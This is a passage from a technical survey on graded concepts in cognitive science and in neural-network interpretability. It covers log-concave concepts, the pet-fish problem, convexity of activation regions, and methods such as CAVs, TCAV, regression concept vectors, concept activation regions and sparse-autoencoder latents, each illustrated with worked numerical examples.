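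But quasi-concavity can fail when we combine concepts from different domains by multiplying their degrees. In Tull's example, an item has a value x in one domain and a value y in another, both from 0 to 1, and the two concepts are C(x) = 1 − x/2 and D(y) = (y² + 1)/2. The item with x = y = 0 scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the item with x = y = 1 scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The item halfway between them scores 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.47. This is lower than both, so the combined concept is not quasi-concave, although C and D each are.

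Tull therefore requires graded concepts to be log-concave, which is a stricter condition:

C(λx + (1−λ)y) ≥ C(x)<sup>λ</sup> · C(y)<sup>1−λ</sup>

Here x and y are any two items and λ is any number from 0 to 1, so λx + (1−λ)y is a point on the line between them. If x fits to degree 0.9 and y to degree 0.4, the item halfway between them must fit to at least √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Quasi-concavity alone would require only 0.4. Products of log-concave functions are always log-concave, so multiplying them cannot produce the dip. Tull also proves that no wider class of functions can combine quasi-concavity, multiplication across domains and a few basic curves such as straight slopes.

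The definition covers yes-or-no regions, whose only degrees are 0 and 1, and the curves for "short", "medium" and "tall". It also covers concepts built from examples. Every point in the smallest convex region that contains the examples has degree 1, and the degree falls with distance from that region.

Tull describes the degree as the extent to which an item is an instance of a concept, but whether it behaves like membership or typicality depends on the size of the core, the region where the degree is 1. With a wide core, a robin and a penguin can both be birds to degree 1, as they should be if the degree measures membership. If the core contains only a single best bird, every other bird has a degree below 1, and the degree behaves like typicality.

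### Learning the curves from pictures

In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to learn log-concave concepts from images. The network is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. On each dimension of the compressed space, its encoder gives a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a centre and a width, rather than a single position. Shaikh and colleagues assign one dimension to each domain and give every label its own bell curve, so "red" is a centre and a width on the colour dimension. Training reduces both the difference between the image and its reconstruction and the mismatch between the encoder's curves and the curves of the image's labels.

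The training set consisted of 3,000 computer-generated pictures of a single coloured shape. Each picture had one of three labels in each of four domains (colour, size, shape and position), so the network learned 12 concepts, each described by two numbers. To classify a new picture, the model picks the label in each domain whose curve is closest to the encoder's. On 300 test pictures, it was 100% accurate for colour and shape, 99% for size and 97% for position. Shaikh and colleagues also trained a version on 12,000 pictures that each had only one of the four labels, and it was still at least 92% accurate in every domain.

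The model received no information about the order of the labels, but "medium" ended up between "small" and "large". In a version with seven colours, the labels lined up in rainbow order. The colours at the two ends differed between runs, since hues form a circle and a line has to break it somewhere.

Shaikh and colleagues did not compare these curves with human judgements, so it is unknown how closely the curves resemble people's concepts. The labels came from fixed ranges in the drawing software, so a shape of scale 0.169 was labelled "small" and one of 0.171 "medium". The researchers expect people to find such cases hard.

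The learned values for colour also leave a gap between "green", centred at −0.08, and "red", centred at 0.83, because both curves are narrow. A colour halfway between them would be red to degree 0.03 and green to a degree below 0.001. In a fuzzy vocabulary the two degrees would add up to 1.

A bell curve also fits some concepts poorly. It suits "red", whose best examples lie between less good ones. The curve for "large", however, peaks at a moderately large shape and then declines, so a shape far beyond the peak would count as less large. For "large", typicality rises with size, so a curve that rises and then levels off at 1 would represent it better. Tull's definition allows such curves, so this limitation comes from the choice of Gaussians.

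Shaikh and colleagues also rescale each curve so that the area under it is 1, which makes it a probability density. The curve for "red" then describes where red things are likely to lie in the space. It doesn't by itself give the probability that a given thing is red, because calculating that would also require the curves for the other colours and how common each colour is.

### Combining degrees, and the pet fish

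A graded concept can be represented by a bell curve centred on its prototype. If the curve has width 1, an item at distance z from the prototype fits the concept to degree C(z) = exp(−z²/2), which is 0.61 at one unit and 0.14 at two. A concept may have one such curve for colour and another for size. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (Tull, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the degrees from separate domains, so an item one unit off in colour and two units off in size fits the concept to degree 0.08. Fuzzy logic uses the minimum, which is 0.14.

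| Units off in colour | Units off in size | Product rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Under the minimum rule, only the worst domain affects the score, so an item with the perfect colour scores no better than one whose colour is two units off. The product rule takes every departure into account. With these curves, it gives the same result as applying C to the straight-line distance in the combined space, which is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 units for the item in the middle row.

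Products shrink as domains are added. An item that is one unit off in each of ten domains scores 0.007 under the product rule and 0.61 under the minimum rule, so product scores are hard to compare between concepts with different numbers of domains. The minimum rule also avoids the dip in Tull's example without requiring log-concavity. If the items that reach a given degree in each domain form a convex set, so do the items that reach it in both, which means the case for log-concavity depends on a preference for multiplication.

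Both rules also miss connections between domains. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of bananas, whose sweetness and colour are correlated. A green banana is normally not sweet, but separate curves for sweetness and colour cannot represent that link.

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised a better-known problem in 1981. A guppy is a mediocre example of a pet and of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose its typicality is 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish. The minimum rule then gives 0.5 for "pet fish" and the product rule gives 0.3. Neither rule can give more than the lower input, so both fail. This failure concerns typicality. Both rules get the membership of a guppy in a living-room tank right, because it is fully a pet and fully a fish, and the rules correctly make it fully a pet fish. Membership has its own exceptions, such as the mushrooms that everyone counted as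 "fruits or vegetables".

Rescaling can remove part of the problem. "Pet" and "fish" apply to the same domains, such as size and habitat, but their prototypes are far apart. Suppose that on one dimension the typical pet is at 0, the typical fish is at 4 and the guppy is at 2. With the curve C, the guppy fits each concept to degree 0.14. The product of the two degrees is only 0.018, but this is the highest product on the line. If we divide all the products by this maximum, the guppy scores 1 as a pet fish and an animal at 0, such as a dog, scores 0.018.

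The rescaled score only compares an item with the best one possible, so it can measure typicality but not membership. The best example of "a fish that is a mammal" would score 1, even though no fish is a mammal. Rescaling also cannot add attributes that neither prototype has. For example, people may picture a pet fish in a glass bowl, but typical pets and typical fish don't live in bowls, and a bowl is not a midpoint between the places where they do live.

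### Convexity in trained networks

Cognitive scientists usually construct conceptual spaces from people's similarity judgements, which take a long time to collect. A trained network's activations already form a space with distances, so researchers can check whether concepts occupy convex regions in it. A CAV's classifier cannot test this, because its flat boundary always divides the space into two convex halves. Kernel-based methods allow curved regions.

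Tětková and colleagues measure convexity in two ways. For straight-line convexity, they take two inputs that the model assigns to the same class and compute ten evenly spaced points between their activations at some layer. They run these points through the remaining layers and count how many the model assigns to that class. For graph convexity, they link each input to the ten inputs with the closest activations, find the shortest path between two members of a class, and calculate what share of the intermediate inputs belong to the class. The graph version allows for data that lie on a curved surface, which a straight line would leave.

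They applied both measures to models for photographs, wrist-sensor recordings, spoken digits, newsgroup posts and images of blood cells. The scores were clearly higher than random class labels would produce, and they generally rose with fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Some of this convexity is automatic, because the final step of a standard classifier divides the last layer with flat boundaries, which makes the straight-line score there always 100%.

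Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning also tended to be easier for the model to recognise afterwards. Tětková and colleagues call this association strong, but the correlations were 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for straight-line convexity. Convexity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation between classes in how well the model recognises them.

In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues compared graph convexity with people's sense of similarity. They used an existing collection of 4.7 million answers from people asked to pick the odd one out of three photographs of objects. A model's odd one out is the photograph left after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time. People agree with one another 67% of the time, which sets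 the noise ceiling. The convexity scores in the following table are averages over 27 broad categories of objects, and all values are from each model's last layer.

| Vision model | Graph convexity before fine-tuning | After | Odd-one-out agreement before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% | 72.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| ViT large | 58.7% | 68.3% | 34.5% | 44.5% |
| BEiT base | 20.5% | 64.8% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
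| BEiT large | 20.2% | 71.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 66.3% | 41.2% | 33.8% |
| data2vec large | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41.8% | 35.4% |

Fine-tuning made all six models more convex, by 27 percentage points on average, but agreement with people rose by less than one point on average. For the two data2vec models, agreement fell almost to the level of guessing. Convexity and agreement increased together in the first half of the layers, but the two were strongly negatively correlated in the late layers of the fine-tuned models.

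Dorszewski and colleagues also adjusted the activations directly to match people's choices. In the last layer of the six models without fine-tuning, this raised agreement by 13.7 points and convexity by 3.1 points on average, and convexity rose in five of the six. In most of the fine-tuned models, convexity fell slightly. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a classifier may lose information about how similar its classes are because it only needs to keep them apart. Graded concepts depend on that information, and convexity does not guarantee it, since a network could have a perfectly convex region for birds and still place penguins nearer its centre than robins.

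Both studies examine regions with yes-or-no edges, and a convexity score describes a whole region, so it doesn't measure the degree to which a single photograph belongs to a concept. A test of Tull's definition would have to score each item first, then check the convexity of the set of items scoring at least 0.9, the set scoring at least 0.7, and so on.

### Archetypes in a vision model

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a different kind of convex region for DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on its activations. SAEs are usually built on the assumption that each concept is a direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to most others. Many of the latents did not fit this assumption well. Some pointed in opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, and others formed tight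 clusters.

Fel and colleagues suggest that an activation is a sum of several points, each from a separate convex region whose corners are archetypes, or extreme examples. The activation for a patch of a rabbit photograph might combine a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals, a point near "brown" in a region for colours and a point near "fluffy" in a region for textures.

The design of the network makes this plausible. Each attention head in DINOv2 computes a weighted average of vectors from different parts of an image. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the head's output lies in the convex region that those vectors span. The layer then transforms the outputs of its heads and adds them. A graded score would be the weight of one archetype within its region, such as 0.8 for "rabbit" and 0.2 for "squirrel". Like the degrees of "short", "medium" and "tall", these weights add up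 to 1, whereas an SAE latent has no fixed maximum.

Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns. A straight line between two activations soon leaves the area where real activations occur, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. Weighted averages of as few as ten archetypes per image reconstructed the activations more accurately than the SAE. However, it is easier to fit archetypes to a single image than to fit latents to every image.

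Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations of one layer do not determine the regions. A regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles but also the sum of three line segments. The same point could have weights on two sets of three archetypes or on three pairs, and a score of 0.8 for "rabbit" might exist in only one of these descriptions. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possible descriptions.

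### Quality dimensions from language models

In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) obtain quality dimensions from text. A language model can turn a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. To score a banana for sweetness, they multiply each number in the embedding of "food item banana" by the corresponding number in the embedding of "a very sweet food" and add up the results. An older method finds a direction from a few example words, but that direction may represent the wrong property, such as yellowness if banana is the only sweet example.

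Kumar and colleagues tested the method on pairs of foods, which the model had to rank by sweetness, saltiness or one of four other taste dimensions. An unmodified version of the language model Llama 3 ranked 53.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Descriptions such as "a very sweet food" were in a different part of the space from the names of foods. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 123 properties, such as "long river", to bring the description of each property closer to seven examples of it. Accuracy rose to 72.4%, although the training data included none of the taste ratings.

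Kumar and colleagues also compared their sweetness scores with people's average ratings of 590 foods. A version with additional training on rankings reached a correlation of 0.75. It correctly placed most very sweet foods and many that are not sweet, but it was less accurate for foods in between. For example, it overrated coffee with sugar and underrated cola. A graded score should improve on a yes-or-no label for these intermediate foods. They leave a formal evaluation of the degrees to future work.

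The prototype in this method describes an extreme case, so the score measures intensity. That is appropriate for sweetness, which is a quality dimension. A typicality score for "fruit" would need a region across several such dimensions, since the sweetest fruit is not necessarily the most typical.

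## Reading graded concepts out of a trained network

An analyst can look for graded concepts in a trained network's activations without retraining the network. The main methods compute a concept score by measuring an input's position along a concept activation vector (CAV), fitting a direction to continuous measurements, comparing the input with stored examples, or reading the activation of a single neuron or latent. These methods need different information from people, and that information largely determines what the score can mean.

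### Position along a concept activation vector

Suppose h is the list of activations that a layer computes for an input, v is a CAV of length 1, and b is a constant. The concept score is

s(h) = v · h + b

The dot means multiplying each number in v by the corresponding number in h and adding up the results. The score is the input's signed distance from the flat boundary between concept and non-concept examples, positive on the concept's side and negative on the other.

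Kim and colleagues found v and b by training a linear classifier. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, use a shorter recipe:

1. Run the concept images and an equal number of random images through the network and record their activations.
2. Average the activations of all the images to get an overall mean, m.
3. Average the activations of the concept images alone. The CAV points from m to this average, rescaled to length 1.
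4. Set b = −v · m, so that an input at the overall mean scores 0.

With 60 images in each set, the recipe distinguished concept images from random ones with an average accuracy of 82% to 95%, depending on the vision model. A standard linear classifier reached 81% to 93% and took on average 46 times as long to compute.

The training labels are only "concept" and "not concept", so this procedure doesn't ensure that the distance follows typicality or degree of membership. The most natural reading of the score is intensity, since a higher score means that the activations lie further in the direction that separates the two sets. The score is in the layer's own units, which have no meaning outside the network, so a score of 3 for "striped" can't be compared with a score of 3 for "bird".

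Some linear classifiers also convert the distance into an estimated probability that an image came from the concept set rather than the random set. This estimate assumes the same mixture of images as in training. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of birds and other pictures gives an image 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 that it shows a bird. In a collection where only one picture in a hundred shows a bird, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 0.08.

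Researchers who study language models often use the cosine instead of the distance. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models generate roughly two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations for stories about one pole from the average for stories about the other. The score of a word in a new text is the cosine of the angle between its activations and the resulting direction. Scores run from −1 to 1, and negative scores indicate the pole whose average was subtracted. Because the cosine divides by the length of the activation vector h, doubling every activation doesn't change the score.

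Cosines for different concepts are not directly comparable because they have different centres and spreads. When Scherbakov and colleagues analyse several concepts together, they subtract each concept's average cosine and divide by its standard deviation.

They also checked their scores on real conversations and web pages. For each pole, they kept the 128 texts with the most extreme scores, and another language model judged whether the marked passages clearly expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model family, and nearly all had 16 or more. This is good evidence about the ends of the scale, but it does not establish that texts with middling scores express the concept moderately.

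### The choice of non-concept examples

A CAV depends as much on the examples without the concept as on the examples with it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse CAVs as random vectors, whose values vary with the examples an analyst happens to draw. For a CAV that is the difference between the two sets' averages, the expected value is

E[v] = μ<sub>concept</sub> − μ<sub>non-concept</sub>

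where each μ is the average activation of the whole population from which the analyst draws. FastCAV gives the same direction when the two sets are equally large. More examples reduce the random variation around this expected value, but they do not change the value itself, which depends on the kind of picture the analyst chose as non-concept examples.

The choice of non-concept photographs can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a layer has two activations, one that responds to bird-like shapes and one to outdoor backgrounds, and that the bird photographs average (4, 4). If the non-concept photographs are empty landscapes that average (0, 4), the CAV points along (4, 0) and the background has no effect. If they are photographs of rooms that average (0, 0), the CAV points along (4, 4) and the background counts as much as the shape.

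| Photograph | Activations | Score with landscapes as non-concept | Score with rooms as non-concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin in a kitchen | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Penguin on a beach | (3, 4) | 3.0 | 4.9 |

The scores use CAVs of length 1 and leave out the constant b, which does not affect their order. The robin gets a higher bird score than the penguin on one CAV and a lower one on the other, although the network, the bird photographs and the two new photographs are the same for both.

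Real CAVs vary a lot even when all the non-concept images come from one large collection. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept images fixed and drew 30 different sets of random images. The resulting CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.83 with FastCAV, depending on the model, and only 0.22 to 0.45 with the standard classifier. All of the variation in FastCAV comes from the choice of random images, while part of the variation in the standard classifier comes from randomness in its training, which can give different results on the same images.

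A concept vector can be accurate even if its direction depends heavily on the examples used to find it. Vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from only eight stories for each pole ranked a new story about the concept above a story about its opposite 81% to 93% of the time (medians for three models). Yet two vectors computed from separate sets of eight stories per pole typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per pole, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. Many different boundaries can divide two well-separated groups of points, and each may order the points within a group differently. Neither study measured how much the order of individual inputs changes, so the practical effect on graded scores remains uncertain. If the inputs differ mainly along a few directions, two different CAVs could still rank them similarly.

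A concept's definition can also include a specific contrast. Scherbakov and colleagues define a direction by a pair of opposites rather than by a single concept. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, similarly built vectors for handwritten digits from pairs of examples on either side of the boundary between two digits. The vector from 6 to 0 was quite unlike the vector from 7 to 0, while the vectors from 7 to 0 and from 9 to 0 were similar. A high score for "0" therefore means "more like a 0 than like a 6" on the first vector and "more like a 0 than like a 7" on the second.

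In their 2025 analysis, Schnoor and colleagues also deliberately manipulated a CAV for an image classifier to push the measured influence of a concept on three classes toward signs they had chosen in advance. Different choices of sign gave clearly different results for the same network. They describe this attack as a worst case, and it does not measure how much an honest analyst's choices usually matter.

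### A concept's influence on a class

The attack was aimed at TCAV, which measures something other than how much of a concept an input has. For one photograph of a zebra, TCAV starts from the sensitivity

S(h) = ∇z(h) · v

where z is the network's score for "zebra" and ∇z(h) lists how fast z changes as each activation changes. The sensitivity is thus the slope of the zebra score in the direction of the CAV.

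A photograph can have a high concept score but almost no sensitivity, meaning that slightly strengthening the concept would barely change the class probability. Suppose the network's probability for "zebra" is 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), where s is the stripe score. The slope of this function is 0.25 at s = 0 but only about 0.02 at s = 4, because the probability is already 98% there and can rise little further.

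TCAV discards the size of the slope and reports only the share of zebra photographs for which it is positive. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, identify this step as a source of instability. If a concept has no real influence on a photograph's zebra score, the estimated slope falls slightly above or below zero by chance. More examples bring the estimate closer to zero, but its sign remains random. The same CAV is also used for every photograph, so a small change in it can reverse many signs at once.

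The usual remedy is to divide the examples into batches, compute a CAV for each batch, and average the resulting TCAV scores. Each of these CAVs comes from fewer examples and is therefore noisier. α-TCAV uses all the examples for a single CAV and replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth curve. In its calibrated form, each photograph contributes

Φ(S/τ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value, as in Hampton's threshold model, and τ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity across different draws of examples.

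| Sensitivity | Contribution to TCAV | Contribution to α-TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1τ | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.1τ | 1 | 0.54 |
| 3τ | 1 | 0.999 |

If the estimates follow a bell curve and every true sensitivity is equally plausible beforehand, each photograph's contribution is the probability that the concept raises its class score. The class's overall score is the average of these contributions. A gentler version of the curve gives the same average result as the batch method, with no greater variance.

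The calibrated form reduces the instability but does not remove it. When the concept has exactly no influence on a photograph, that photograph's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the analyst collects. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the original yes-or-no count.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on the CUB bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the examples in each setting. The original TCAV scores varied most and those of the gentler version least, while the order of the concepts hardly changed. The weight given to each species when constructing the CAV mattered more. Some attributes are common in certain species, so a CAV for an attribute may partly represent those species. Using a reference CAV that weighted all species equally could considerably change the share of photographs with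 a positive sensitivity. Smoothing accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a direction, but it cannot correct a direction that represents something other than the intended concept.

α-TCAV is therefore a probability, though of a concept's influence and not of its presence.

### Directions fitted to measurements

Where people can measure a concept, an analyst can put the degrees into the training data. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace the two sets of examples with one set of images, each with a measurement c<sub>j</sub>. Their regression concept vector is the v that minimises

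Σ<sub>j</sub> (c<sub>j</sub> − v · h<sub>j</sub>)²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the measurements and the values that v predicts from the activations. The vector points in the direction in which the measurement increases most. For a new image, v · h is an estimate of the measurement in its original units, such as the area of a cell nucleus in pixels.

The method therefore gives an intensity that can be checked against outside measurements. The coefficient of determination, R², is the share of the variation in those measurements that the prediction captures. Analysts should compute it on images left out of the fit, because when a layer has more activations than there are images, the fit can match almost any set of measurements perfectly.

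Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies small patches of breast lymph-node tissue as tumour or not. They trained it on about 40,000 patches, and it classified 92.4% of validation patches correctly. They took the measurements from 300 patches in another dataset, in which annotators had outlined the nuclei. The researchers used the outlines to calculate each patch's average for six properties of nuclei. Three described size and shape: area, eccentricity (how elongated the nuclei are) and the Euler coefficient (a count that depends on holes in a shape). The other three described texture, including contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ strongly, and correlation, which is high when their brightness varies together.

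Regression captured most of these properties in the early layers, but not eccentricity or the Euler coefficient. The results for the Euler coefficient were so unstable that its vectors may have been random directions.

The researchers then measured how each property influenced the tumour score on another 300 patches. Besides TCAV, they used a score that takes the size of the sensitivities into account:

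Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

If R² is 0.5 and the mean sensitivity is 2, Br is 1 when the standard deviation is 1 but only 0.25 when it is 4. A property gets a large Br only if the regression fits well and the sensitivities are consistent. The researchers then divide all the Br scores by the largest absolute value, so a score of 1 or −1 marks the most influential property among those compared, not the maximum possible influence.

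Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast usually raised the tumour score. Correlation, a texture measure, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so it lowered the tumour score in most patches and was the strongest influence of the six. For the unstable Euler coefficient, a test of the TCAV scores gave a p-value of 0.01, right at the significance threshold, while the test of the Br scores gave 1.0. Including R² in the Br formula removed an influence that was probably spurious. The importance of contrast agrees with medical practice, since pathologists treat unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign.

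An analyst could also fit a vector v to people's typicality ratings instead of physical measurements, so that v · h predicts typicality. The prediction would still change at a constant rate along v. If the best reds lie in the middle of a direction from orange to purple, position along that direction doesn't rank colors by typicality. The regression could succeed only if the layer also had a direction that represented closeness to the best red.

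### Likeness to examples

A flat boundary also fails when a concept occurs in several separate parts of the activation space. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network has to separate the four animals, but its training does not require a flat boundary with tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other. If the four groups sit at the corners of a square, with the striped animals at opposite corners, no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

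A concept activation region (CAR) uses distances to individual examples instead. A kernel k(h, h′) is a function that is large when two inputs have similar activations and small when they do not. With N examples that have the concept, at p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, and N counterexamples, at q<sub>1</sub> to q<sub>N</sub>, the concept density of an input is

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ k(h, p<sub>n</sub>) − (1/N) Σ k(h, q<sub>n</sub>)

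An input's concept density is its average closeness to the concept's examples minus its average closeness to the counterexamples. The simplest concept activation region (CAR) contains every point where this density is positive. Comparing each new input with every example is slow, so Crabbé and van der Schaar usually train a support vector classifier, which keeps only the examples that define its curved boundary. The resulting region may have several separate parts, unlike the convex regions of conceptual spaces.

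A comparison of concept activation regions (CARs) with linear concept activation vectors (CAVs) used networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and CUB birds, with 200 examples and 200 counterexamples per concept. On new inputs, the CAR classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in the later layers. Those layers have fewer activations, which makes it harder to separate examples from counterexamples with a flat boundary. However, some of the bird classifiers in two of the layers did no better than chance.

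Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with a TCAR score, the share of a class's inputs that lie inside the concept's region. They correlate both scores with the share of inputs in each class that human annotators labeled as having the concept.

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

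The design of the comparison favours TCAR, because the annotations record how often a concept occurs in a class, which is what TCAR estimates. TCAV measures whether the concept raises the class score, and a network might recognise yellow wings perfectly but never use them to identify a species. The bird concept labels also follow the majority vote of Koh and colleagues, which gives all photographs of a species the same label for each concept. The true share of a species' photographs that show a concept is therefore always 0 or 1, so the bird data can't test whether TCAR estimates intermediate shares correctly.

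The region is a yes-or-no category, but the density is a graded score. It resembles typicality in Hampton's sense because it measures similarity to known members, though it uses individual examples instead of a single prototype. It also depends on how many examples of each kind the analyst collected. Suppose 90 of 100 bird photographs show robins and 10 show penguins, and the two kinds form very compact groups that lie far apart. A new robin then has a density of about 0.9 and a new penguin about 0.1. With 50 photographs of each, both would have about 0.5. The penguin's score of 0.1 therefore results from the mix of photographs and does not necessarily match people's idea of a bird.

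Yes-or-no training sets leave out the order of the grades, as another experiment in the same paper illustrates. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined a network that predicts whether men with prostate cancer will die of it, and looked for the five grades that doctors use to describe how likely the cancer is to spread. They treated each grade as a separate concept and trained five classifiers, which were 90% to 100% accurate. But a classifier for grade 3 treats grades 2 and 5 alike as "not grade 3". A regression concept vector fitted to the numbers 1 to 5 would use the order.

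### More of a concept, or more like its examples

A small calculation shows how a linear score differs from a density. Suppose the examples of a concept have activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the counterexamples have (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and (−3, 0). The CAV is then (1, 0), so the linear score is the first activation. The density uses the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points.

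| Point | Linear score | Closeness to examples | Closeness to counterexamples | Concept density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.74 | 0.004 | 0.73 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0.58 | 0.0001 | 0.58 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The new point at (10, 0) has by far the highest linear score, but its density is almost zero because no example is near it. The linear score measures how much of the concept is present, while the density measures how closely the input resembles the examples. The density is highest at (2, 0), in the middle of the examples, where a prototype would be.

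Which score is better depends on the concept. If the concept is "large", the point at (10, 0) may be a very large object, and the linear score orders the points correctly. For "red", the point may be a deep maroon, and the density score comes closer to people's judgement. The point may also be an input unlike anything in either set, such as a corrupted image. A linear classifier that converts distance into probability would give such an image a probability close to 1 of having the concept.

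A density of zero is also ambiguous. The point at (0, 0) is a plausible borderline case because it is equally close to the examples and the counterexamples, whereas the point at (10, 0) is close to neither. An analyst can distinguish them by reporting both closeness values, not just their difference.

The density also depends on the width of the kernel. If the kernel is exp(−d²/200), which falls off ten times more slowly, the closeness of (10, 0) to the examples rises to about 0.73 and its closeness to the counterexamples to about 0.49. Its concept density is then about 0.24, higher than the 0.08 or so at (2, 0). With a wide enough kernel, the density behaves like the linear score over this range, so anyone who claims that it measures typicality has to justify the width.

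### Activation strength in neurons and latents

With a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder latent, the analyst doesn't supply examples but takes the score directly from the network. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the activation of latent i as

z<sub>i</sub> = σ(w<sub>i</sub> · h + b<sub>i</sub>)

where w<sub>i</sub> is a direction that the autoencoder has learned and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. A common choice sets every negative value to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. Above zero, the activation is then a linear score like the distance along a CAV, and the point at (10, 0) would again score highest.

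In the autoencoder's reconstruction, each latent adds its own vector multiplied by its activation z<sub>i</sub>, so doubling z<sub>i</sub> doubles that contribution. The activation is therefore an intensity, though not necessarily the intensity of anything people have a word for.

Language models that propose names for latents usually work from the texts on which a latent is most active. Liu and Deng criticise the resulting descriptions as often superficial, and note that they cover only where a latent is active, not what it does. Liu and Deng instead used the network's weights to calculate which words each latent makes more likely. One latent raised the probability of "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words.

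Liu and Deng then set selected latents to zero in two language models and measured the change in the score of the word that each latent favoured most. For comparison, they zeroed a latent of similar size that favoured no coherent group of words. The selected latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 units for the selected latents and at most 0.13 for the others. They ran each test on the text where the latent was most active, so the results support the latents' names at high activation but do not show what the latents do when they are weakly active.

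Some latents may not represent a nameable concept. Liu and Deng found that only about a quarter of the latents in two versions of the language model Gemma 2 favoured a coherent group of words. That share depends on cut-offs they chose by inspecting examples. A latent that fails their test may still represent something broader than a group of words, or it may affect which earlier words the network attends to. In the latter case, its activation would measure the degree of a step in the computation rather than the degree of a human concept.

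### Thresholds and bands

Researchers who name neurons in vision models have traditionally kept only the highest activations, so the name can depend on the threshold they choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 9 for robins, 6 for penguins and 3 for aeroplanes. An analyst would call it a robin neuron at a threshold of 8, a bird neuron at 5, and a neuron for things with wings at 2.

A method called Clustered Compositional Explanations divides the range into bands and explains each one separately. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, extend it so that it no longer needs images in which people have outlined every object. The procedure is as follows:

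1. Run a collection of images through the network and record how active the neuron is at each place in each image.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the activations into five bands, from weakest to strongest.
3. For each band, mark all the pixels where the activation falls within it.
4. Mark the pixels that belong to each concept. The original method uses human outlines, and the extension uses a model that can find objects from their names.
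5. Search for the combination of up to three concepts whose pixels best match the band, such as "(cat and white) or dog".

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a band matches a concept's area. It is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one of them. With bands, the aeroplanes in the invented example would get their own explanation instead of being excluded for falling below a threshold.

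La Rosa and Gilpin applied both versions to 512 neurons in a network that recognises types of places. The following averages are for the original version, with human outlines.

| Band | IoU | Share of the band inside the concept's area | Share of the concept's area inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 35% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 23% | 14% |
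| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 18% | 14% |

The extension gave similar values, from 0.212 in the weakest band to 0.079 in the strongest. Even in the strongest band, fewer than a fifth of the pixels lay inside the area of the best-matching concepts in the original version.

IoU can be used to compare different explanations of the same band, but not to rank the bands by how meaningful they are, because large areas overlap more than small ones by chance alone. If a band and an unrelated concept each cover half of all pixels, their expected IoU is about 0.33. If each covers 5%, it is about 0.03. Very strong activations are usually rare, so the strongest band probably covers a much smaller area than the weaker ones. The table therefore doesn't show that weak activations have clearer meanings than strong ones.

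### What a weak activation means

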